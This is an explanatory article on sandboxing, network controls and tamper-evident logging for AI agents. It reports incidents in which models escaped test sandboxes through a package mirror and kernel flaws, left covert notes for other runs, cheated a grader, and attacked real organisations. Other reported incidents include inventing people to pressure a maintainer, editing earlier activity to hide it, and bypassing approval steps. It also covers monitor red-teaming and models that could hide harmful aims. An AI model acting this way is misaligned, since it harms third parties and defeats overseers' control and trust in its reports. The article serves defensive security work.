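|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | A gap in the rules exposes the user's files; a kernel flaw exposes the whole machine | Almost no delay, but some programs fail |
| Container | The kernel | The host and every other container on it | Little delay, but someone has to maintain the container's files |
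| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | A flaw in gVisor exposes a program that is itself confined, so reaching the host usually takes a second flaw | Slower file and network operations; some programs do not work |
| Firecracker | The processor, the virtualisation software and a few virtual devices | A flaw in the agent's kernel exposes only its own virtual machine; a flaw in the virtualisation software exposes the host | By Amazon's figures, about an eighth of a second to start and 5 MB of extra memory, plus a separate kernel to maintain |

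A small virtual machine is usually worth the overhead if the model is allowed to run any code. Operating-system rules may be more practical for a developer who wants an agent to edit files on a laptop, because the agent can work on the files where they are.

None of these layers controls where network traffic may go. An agent in a well-built virtual machine with an open internet connection can still send everything it has read to an outside server.

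### Controlling outbound traffic

The safest starting point is to block all outbound traffic and then admit only what a task needs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code does this:

1. The sandbox has one connection, which leads to a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox.
2. The agent's program asks the proxy to connect it to a named site.
3. The proxy makes the connection if the name is on the allowed list. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user.

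A program that ignores the proxy cannot reach the network. Most database drivers ignore it, so they fail inside the sandbox even when their server is on the allowlist. This is an advantage for the support agent, because its script cannot open a connection to the ticket database.

If the list of allowed sites includes a large one such as GitHub so that the agent can download code, the agent can probably upload data there too. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the site name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach sites that are not on the list.

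An allowed domain name can also lead to an unexpected address. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to the address where many cloud machines fetch their credentials. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address the name resolved to. Redirects need similar care. In October, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by Claude, including using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

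A proxy that decrypts traffic can inspect the whole request, so a company can program it to allow downloads and refuse uploads. It can also act as a credential broker, which keeps keys outside the sandbox. In an experimental Claude Code setting, the agent's program puts a placeholder in its request, and the proxy replaces it with the real key if the destination is on the list allowed for that key.

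To set up this protection, the user has to name each credential, because Claude Code has no built-in list. If the user supplies a pattern to find the secret within a file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the real file readable by default. The proxy also becomes part of the trusted computing base, since it holds the keys and can read the agent's encrypted traffic.

### What Claude Code switches on by default

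Claude Code's sandbox is off until a user or administrator turns it on. The remaining defaults in this table apply once it is on.

| Setting | Default | Stricter choice for an untrusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On, with the administrator requiring it |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it | Claude Code exits |
| If a command fails in the sandbox | The model may ask to retry it outside | No retries outside |
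| Files a command can read | Almost the whole computer, including credential files | The project, plus the system files that programs need |
| Files a command can change | The project folder and a temporary folder | The same |
| Sites a command can contact | None until someone approves them | A fixed list with no prompts |

The retry outside the sandbox is the most worrying default if the model may be hostile, because the model itself initiates it. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, or the command runs without review. A rule that automatically approves a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. A user who turns on the sandbox but keeps one of the broad approval rules common among Claude Code users may therefore have allowed the model to run commands outside it without a prompt.

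Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. If a user blocks commands from reading a file, Claude Code's own file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule forbids that. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, and so do shell commands on native Windows. Anthropic advises users who want a single boundary to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or Anthropic's standalone sandbox program.

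Within its scope, the sandbox protects itself fairly well. It blocks changes to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and extensions, even inside the project folder, because a command that edited them could grant itself more access. The only way for users to lift this protection is to switch off file isolation. Users can also exempt individual commands from the sandbox, but this is risky if the command runs a script in the project folder, because the model could rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access.

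Most of the lenient defaults probably exist for convenience. Docker, for example, does not work inside the sandbox, and some test tools hang. A company that enforces the strict settings will have to find out which of its developers' tools break.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

A sandboxed agent often needs to install software. Many companies let it fetch packages from an internal mirror so that it doesn't need a direct internet connection. But the mirror is connected to the internet, so the agent is still connected indirectly.

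OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident describes an environment of this kind. Each test ran in a container, and agents could install software from an internally hosted copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package manager. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

While looking for the test's answers, some agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

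| Layer | Purpose | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between runs | Stop agents on different tasks from cooperating | Agents left each other notes in Artifactory, at first using a login that OpenAI had given them all |
| Container | Confine code to one run | Agents took control of the virtual machine around their container |
| Outbound network rules | Prevent internet access | The rules blocked one agent's direct attempt, but it then got out through Artifactory |
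| Package mirror | Supply software without giving agents internet access | Unknown flaws turned it into a relay to the internet |
| The mirror's own container | Contain a break-in to Artifactory | A publicly known kernel flaw gave agents control of the machine underneath |
| Internal access controls | Limit what one compromised machine can reach | Agents became administrators of a research cluster and obtained tokens for other internal services |

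Agents began leaving notes in Artifactory without exploiting any flaw. They were allowed to use the storage, but they used it for something OpenAI had not intended, which made it a covert channel like the bill in Lampson's example. Agents could then build on discoveries from separate runs, so isolating each run from the internet did not isolate the runs from each other.

OpenAI also learned that repairing one flaw at a time does little to contain agents. Agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory in May, one of the warning signs described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, after agents had overloaded the service, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the flaw it had identified. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents found a different way out the next day. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI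 removed Artifactory from the environment, which closes that route even if the software has more flaws.

The test gave agents a reason to look for a way out of the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it.

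This account comes largely from OpenAI, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Hugging Face's investigation supports the central claim, because it had independently found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the outside storage account that the agents used.

### The connections Anthropic did not know about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. Among 141,006 runs where this could have happened, Anthropic found six, across three incidents, in which a model entered other organisations' real systems. The evaluation company Irregular had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left them connected to the internet, so no model had to break out of a sandbox.

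Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a single run can do a lot of damage. In one of the six, a model published a malicious package to a public software registry, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another incident, which spanned four of the runs, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found nothing else as severe. It believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible because the models used an open connection and, in the first three incidents, relied on basic attack techniques.

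The prompts made the mistake worse because they included a false statement that the model had no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A false statement about the environment is worse than none, and this one would not have restrained a hostile model, even one that believed it.

According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access in its own test of Claude Mythos 5, so there was no network boundary to misconfigure. This was the institute's standard practice at the time but no longer is.

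### What the developers changed

Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside evaluators' cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, then restarted them with several layers of defence.

- **Checks before each run.** Evaluators should verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. They should first have the model inspect the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, since agents faced with an impossible one tend to look elsewhere.
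- **Stronger isolation.** Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to more robust sandboxes. It also has unreleased models attack its virtualisation software so that engineers can fix the weaknesses they find.
- **Sealed networks.** By default, an evaluator's sandbox should connect only to the service that runs the model, with the access keys kept outside.
- **Blocking in real time.** A classifier looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags a call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
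- **Clear limits in the prompt.** Evaluators should state which systems are in scope and write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access.

Anthropic had already begun a company-wide security effort in April. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired shared internal services and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort tightened the company's main systems but missed evaluations, especially those that third parties ran.

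The escape test is a good way to find ordinary weaknesses, but if the model being tested is scheming, it could find one and not report it. Evaluators should therefore also use other models and human testers, and watch what the model tries as well as what it reports.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the July incidents, and that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. But the engineers built the live monitors after studying these incidents, so the result does not show how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of escape. The monitors are useful as a second layer behind a sealed network but would be a poor substitute for one.

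*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, after Claude had taken more unintended actions on real websites.

OpenAI's changes are similar. It now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, with independent network controls at both the sandbox and the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. During the July incident, agents with administrator access created public entry points that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

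### Misconfiguration, unknown flaws and tasks that need the internet

Adding layers helps only if they do not all depend on the same thing. Suppose the sandbox fails with probability *p*₁, the network controls fail with probability *p*₂, and an attacker has to get past both. If the two fail independently, then

P(escape) = *p*₁ × *p*₂

With each at 1%, the chance of an escape is one in 10,000. Now suppose that both layers let traffic through to the same package mirror, and that a flaw in the mirror would bypass them with probability *s*:

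P(escape) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂

If *s* is 0.5%, the chance of an escape rises to about 0.51%, 51 times as high. Strengthening the virtual machine would barely reduce that figure, but removing the mirror would reduce it substantially.

These probabilities also depend on the model. A more capable model finds more flaws and can keep looking for a long time. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An operator who measured *p*₁ with last year's model would probably underestimate it for this year's.

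Misconfiguration is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Before each run, trusted code inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. It should repeat the test during long runs, because people often change production systems, and unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. This test would very likely have caught the open connections in Anthropic's incidents, but it would have missed the route through Artifactory, which looked closed until an agent found a flaw.

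Nobody can test for every unknown flaw, so a practical response is to give the agent fewer things to attack. The company can install the packages the support agent needs before the agent starts, so it doesn't need a live mirror. It can also keep credentials and customer records off the machine that hosts the sandbox, so that an escape gives the agent access to very little. Installing security updates promptly matters too, because the kernel flaw in OpenAI's incident was already public when the agents used it.

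Most companies will never run tests like these, in which developers told highly capable models to hack and switched off the usual safeguards, so an ordinary support agent poses a much smaller risk. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its product harness and instructions could make models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. However, much of that improvement presumably comes from the model following its instructions, and a designer who treats the model as untrusted cannot count on that. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so roughly 30% of the time.

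Tasks that need the internet are the hardest to contain. An agent that researches suppliers or checks current documentation can't do its job in a sealed sandbox. OpenAI gives some research workloads a cache of web content and allows live fetching only case by case. A cache removes most direct contact with outside sites, but its contents may be out of date. If the cache fetches new pages on request, the agent's choice of page can also leak information.

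For evaluations that require internet access, Anthropic plans to work with outside evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope. This would rely on detection instead of blocking access, so the run would have to be halted before it does harm. The alternative is to give up some realism. In July, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of live access against its risks, and its October decision suggests that it now gives the risks more weight.

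Companies can avoid part of this trade-off by dividing the work so that the agent that browses the web never sees private data, which can also limit covert channels. The support agent's ticket-sorting script is even simpler to isolate. It reads one file and writes another, so the company can run it in a small virtual machine with no network connection and delete the machine afterwards. A coding agent that has to test its work against a live outside service needs network access, and someone has to decide which destinations it may reach and keep checking that it can't reach any others.

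## Logs the model cannot write or edit

The easiest record of an agent's work to get is the agent's own summary. At the end of the day, the support agent might write that it closed 31 tickets and refunded $412. If the model is hostile, this summary is very weak evidence of what it did, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's misleading report in the laboratory simulation by Lynch and colleagues showed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record too.

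The policy boundary can keep a better record because every call and response passes through it, and it can write to storage the agent has no credentials for. Each entry shows the call as it was sent, even if the model's later output describes it differently.

Few agents keep a log that an outsider can check without trusting the running software. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept such a log and that in all of them the harness was the only writer of the record. A language model read the source code for this audit, and a second model from another company also found no log that an outsider could check in this way.

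Even a trustworthy harness can fail to record important events. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of 28 runs in one test set lacked tool calls that the model had made. A hostile model could use such replies to learn what the harness rejects without leaving a trace in the log.

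### What an entry for one refund should contain

For the kettle refund, the boundary might write this entry, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "sequence": 48213,
  "time": "2026-12-03T13:58:07Z",
  "trace": "4bf92f35...",
  "agent": "support-agent-kitchen",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "ticket": "4417", "amount_cents": 3800 },
  "policy_version": "refunds-12",
  "decision": "permit",
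  "approver": null,
  "response_digest": "a91c07...",
  "unverified_model_reason": "Customer reports a broken kettle",
  "previous_hash": "77e0b2..."
}
```

The fields differ in how far an investigator can rely on them.

| Field | Who supplies it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The platform, from the credential | Whose credential made the call | Whether someone else used it |
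| Arguments | The model chooses them; the boundary copies them | What the boundary sent | Whether this was the right ticket or amount |
| Policy version and decision | The boundary | Which rules applied and with what result | Whether the rules were sensible |
| Approver | The approval page | Whose account approved the exact call | Whether that person read it |
| Response digest | The boundary, from the server's reply | Whether a stored copy of the reply is genuine | Whether the server's reply was true |
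| Time | The boundary's clock | When the boundary handled the call | When the money moved |
| Trace identifier | The host | Which records probably belong together | Whether they really do, since it is unsigned |
| Stated reason | The model | That the model wrote these words | Everything else |

A tool call's arguments can also contain claims. If the refund tool has a free-text reason field and the model enters "duplicate charge", the log accurately records what the model wrote, but the customer may have paid only once.

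If the boundary narrows a request, it should log both the original and the version it sent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) likewise records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. It also records the sources the agent consulted, the versions of its software and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the form varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

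Some proposed standards require much less. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit entries. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A company that recorded only these fields could show that the support agent had issued a refund, but not on which ticket or for how much.

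The boundary should also log refused and held calls, because a series of refusals may be the only sign that a model is testing what the boundary allows. Such patterns are easier to find when log entries are divided into separate fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched the plain text of an artificial log with a planted attack for policy checks and got 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search by field returned only that one.

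Labels showing who wrote each field matter because readers are poor at working this out themselves. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to explain what had gone wrong in a set of runs and to quote their evidence. The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

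### How a hash chain exposes changes

Keeping the log on a separate machine protects it only while nobody with a grudge or a stolen password can reach that machine. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. In the simplest kind, a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, and H is a cryptographic hash. If someone changes the refund in entry 500 from $50 to $5, the hash of entry 500 changes. Entry 501 still contains the old hash, so the two no longer match.

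An attacker who controls the whole log can repair the break by recomputing entry 501 and everything after it, which takes an ordinary computer seconds for a million entries. The chain protects past entries only if someone outside the attacker's reach holds a later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks agents' calls on a separate machine, lets operators copy the latest hash into outside storage that accepts additions but no changes. If the finance department stores the hash at noon, any later change to the morning's entries will cause a mismatch, but the afternoon's entries remain exposed until the next copy.

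Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone revealed the changes everywhere except at the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. It also missed every fork, in which the log's owner keeps two versions and shows them to different people, because each version is internally consistent. Publishing a summary hash for every 100 entries revealed all the changes and forks. These results follow from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code works. The measured overhead was small, at about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry.

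### How a Merkle tree proves one entry

To check a single refund against a hash chain, an auditor may have to recompute every entry from that refund to the next published hash. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

root = H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*))

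To prove that the second entry is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry itself, *a* and H(*c* ‖ *d*). The auditor computes *b* from the entry, joins it to *a*, hashes the pair, joins the result to H(*c* ‖ *d*) and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root the auditor received earlier, the entry was in the log when that root was computed.

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of *n* entries needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. A log of a million entries needs 20, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A log of two million entries needs 21 hashes.

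Certificate Transparency, the public system that records websites' security certificates, already uses such trees on a huge scale, and *Right to History* (2026) proposes them for agents' actions. Certificate Transparency also offers consistency proofs, which show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An auditor who keeps yesterday's root can request a consistency proof without seeing any customer's data.

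Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 for 100,000 entries. They recommend this for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, but consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that a log kept inside the operator's own systems can expose tampering, but outsiders must still trust the operator. A company worried more about its model than its own staff could send each hour's root to an account the agent cannot reach.

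### Events that never entered the log

Suppose the support agent finds the refund server's key and sends a $50 refund directly, bypassing the boundary. That evening the boundary's log holds 1,000 entries, all with correct hashes. The log would be identical if the refund had never happened, so no calculation on the log alone can reveal the refund.

Zhao proves a general version of this argument. If an unrecorded violation would leave all the independent records unchanged, then signatures, hash chains and published hashes cannot support a claim that every action followed a policy. Bindschaedler and colleagues accordingly state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. The hashes in a similar design, *Mandato* (2026), can verify only entries that reached the log, although the paper promises auditors that they can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator.

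Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by making a harness falsify its own record during a run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the harness's hash-chain check, because the harness had hashed the false version from the start.

### Comparing records from different writers

An unrecorded refund still leaves traces elsewhere. The refund server logs the payment, and network equipment logs the connection. The company can collect the server's log directly and compare the records. Direct collection is now MCP's suggested replacement for its deprecated logging feature.

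| Boundary | Refund server | Network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Paid | Connection from the boundary | Normal refund |
| No entry | Paid | Connection from the agent's sandbox | The agent bypassed the boundary |
| No entry | Paid | Connection from the boundary | The boundary failed to log a call, or someone removed the entry |
| Permitted | Not paid | Connection from the boundary | The payment failed, or the server lost its record |
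| No entry | No record | Connection from the sandbox to an unknown address | Data may have left by another route |

The company has to compare the boundary's log with the server's in both directions, to find payments that the boundary did not permit and permitted refunds that the server did not pay. It should match entries on the ticket and amount as well as the trace identifier, since a script could reuse the identifier of a legitimate call. The bank's statement provides another check, because nobody at the company writes it.

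Zhao's worked example shows why the agent also needs its own credential. A firm's agent emails documents. The agent's signed log contains three external messages, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account. The firm cannot tell which until the gateway also records the program that sent each message.

A missing record calls for similar caution. Zhao would judge a claim such as "a support lead approved every refund above $50 in March" to be contradicted, supported or undecidable. A single refund with no match in a complete approval log contradicts the claim. To support it, the company must take the refunds from a record that no refund could bypass and match each one to an approval. If a storage failure has destroyed one afternoon's approvals, that afternoon's refunds are undecidable, and it would be a mistake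 to treat them as violations. Zhao made up these cases for teaching and reports no trial of the method.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record, a ledger kept outside the harness. It listed all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file the harness changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own record, using rules fixed before the runs. This comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly.

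A run's last tool result never goes back to the model, so for that result the ledger held only a code showing whether the program had succeeded. A language model that knew the rules got 35 of 100 fabrications past the original check by repeating genuine sentences from the record. A stricter version of the check caught all 50 of its attempts in the second round.

The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the adversary was a dishonest harness. The results are good evidence that comparing records finds missing and invented entries, but not that it finds harmful calls. A $38 refund to the wrong customer would appear the same way in the boundary's log, the server's log and the bank statement, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

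### Reviewing a sample

To find that refund, someone has to open the ticket and judge whether the customer deserved the money. A company that issues 1,000 refunds a day cannot check every one. At three minutes each, reviewing a random 5% takes two and a half hours a day.

If the company reviews each call with probability *s*, and a reviewer recognises a bad one with probability *d*, the chance that *n* bad calls all escape is

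(1 − *s* × *d*)ⁿ

provided that the selections and judgments are independent.

| Wrongful $50 refunds | Total loss | All escape a perfect reviewer | All escape a reviewer who recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 20 | $1,000 | 36% | 60% |
| 59 | $2,950 | 5% | 22% |

Sampling the logs is a reasonable way to find a repeated fault, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous call. Deleting a backup or changing a supplier's bank account needs approval beforehand, because it may happen only once.

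The calculation also fails if the model can predict which calls will be reviewed. If staff review every twentieth refund, a hostile model could place its wrongful ones in between. Software that the agent cannot access should decide at random whether to select each call for review, after the call has run. The agent should not be able to read the log or learn which entries a reviewer opened. If the company samples 5% of customers instead of 5% of calls, there is a 95% chance that reviewers will miss all of twenty wrongful refunds to one accomplice. Once a reviewer finds a wrongful refund, it makes sense to review all other refunds issued by that agent or to that customer.

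### Two cases of slow detection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation in which seven models made 122 runs with open internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

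The actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. They then searched all the transcripts, with software and by hand, and found the other actions.

The first warning thus came from a network record that no agent could write. AISI had no system built to monitor the evaluation as it ran, and it was somewhat lucky that the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The same conduct over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The incident also shows the danger of relying on records that an agent can change. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

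The second case took much longer to come to light. Anthropic's October report listed the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among Claude's unintended actions. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through randomly selected web pages, inventing an example task for each and carrying it out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that Claude filled in its form to indicate that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

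Part of those 81 days may have passed between discovery and notification. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip.

The website had an independent record of the tip, but nobody had a reason to compare it with anything. Few test tasks should involve sending a message to the police, so a boundary log that listed the destination of every submitted form would have made the tip easy to find, though someone would still have had to search the log.

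### Privacy and retention

A log detailed enough to investigate refunds also holds customers' names, complaints and purchases. Replacing the data with a hash protects it less than it may seem to. A customer's last four card digits have only 10,000 possible values, so anyone with the log can hash each one and see which matches. A commitment prevents this by adding a long random value:

commitment = H(random value ‖ data)

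The company stores the random value separately and reveals it with the data only when an auditor needs that field. *Mandato* uses commitments for sensitive arguments so the log does not have to hold personal data in bulk.

A company can also encrypt the content of each entry and erase it later by destroying the key. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers digests of the content, so it still verifies after an erasure. The log still shows that a call happened and what the boundary decided, and the design records the erasure as a new entry.

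Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each entry's key from a shared key for its batch. An auditor who receives one entry's key cannot open any other entry, but anyone who obtains the batch key can open every entry in the batch. Deleting an entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because software can derive the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether erasing entries by deleting keys satisfies European data-protection law.

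The case for keeping logs longer is that some incidents surface late. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to examine when the Philadelphia police learned of the tip. Anthropic found the incidents it disclosed in July by reviewing stored transcripts. A sensible compromise is to erase customers' details early and keep the identities, decisions, amounts and hashes for longer. The drawback is that a hash can verify a surviving copy of the server's reply but cannot recover a reply the company has erased.

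### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use.

A July 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

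According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must retain the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, requires a different period. Organisations that use the systems have a similar six-month duty, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. A refund agent is probably not in a high-risk category, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is.

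The Act requires specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These fields record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. By September 2026, a more detailed international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

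Article 12 does not specify who must write the log. Zhao observes that it requires recording but does not name the records that would settle any particular claim. A company could apparently comply with a log that only the harness writes. The legally required record would then omit any refund that bypassed the harness.

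## Testing a design against an uncooperative model

A log records harm after it has happened, so the company will want to test whether the support agent's limits, approvals and sandbox hold before the agent handles real money. The conclusions it can draw from such a test depend on the adversary the test's designers had in mind.

### Tests sorted by adversary

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the source of many published figures on prompt injection. It assumes that the attack comes through a document the agent reads. Each of its 629 security tests pairs one of 97 ordinary tasks with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains planted instructions to send money to someone else. Conventional code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.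 Both scores matter because an agent that refused every request would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

In these tests, the user is honest and the model is at worst gullible. A scheming model could get a perfect security score because it has no reason to follow instructions in a stranger's bill.

| Assumed adversary | Example | The same test for the refund agent | What a good score leaves open |
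|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile document | AgentDojo | A ticket contains an instruction to refund old orders | Harm that nobody planted |
| Nobody; the request is vague | AmPermBench, Intent Contracts | "Refund the kettle" when two customers bought one | Deliberate harm by anyone |
| A persistent outsider | AutoDojo | A customer rewrites the complaint after each refusal | Harm that begins in the model |
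| The model itself | Control evaluations | The model refunds an accomplice and reports a normal day | How often a model would try this |

The refund server enforces its $50 limit in every row, but a detector's score applies only to the row where it was measured, because each adversary produces different calls. For example, planted instructions often lead to actions unrelated to the user's task, while a vague request leads to an ordinary action on the wrong object.

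Results for the models themselves diverge in the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them calls it the company's most robust model yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark, but in an automated audit it was slightly more prone than Claude Opus 5 to bypass steps that required human approval. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Its *System Card* (2026) says it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt-injection test, but refused malicious user requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

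Even two tests with the same adversary can rank models differently. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests when it worked as a coding agent, compared with 83.6% for Opus 5. When they operated a computer through its screen and command line, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%.

### Assuming that the model is hostile

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, separates two questions that most tests combine. To cause harm, a model has to attempt a harmful action, and the attempt has to succeed:

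P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose the support agent attempts a wrongful refund in one task out of 10,000, and the safeguards stop half of those attempts. Harm then occurs in one task out of 20,000. A test of 1,000 tasks will probably find none, because the model so rarely attempts a wrongful refund. If a later version of the model attempts one in every task, the same safeguards will let half of the refunds through.

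A control evaluation measures the second factor. Evaluators assume that the model is working against the safeguards, and they count how often harm gets through. They generally find that safeguards catch many but not all deliberate attempts, and that more capable models can be harder to catch.

Safeguards in real use have gaps too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) reports that, in a three-week exercise, staff of the research groups METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

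Control evaluations cannot show how often a model would attempt harm on its own. Developers try to estimate this by auditing the model's behaviour, but a careful model could defeat the audit. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it could not risk being caught, and then do nothing harmful or act only in ways that stay unnoticed for months. Good behaviour would then not be enough to show that the model had good aims. The company considered this scenario very unlikely for its earlier models because they were poor at hiding things.

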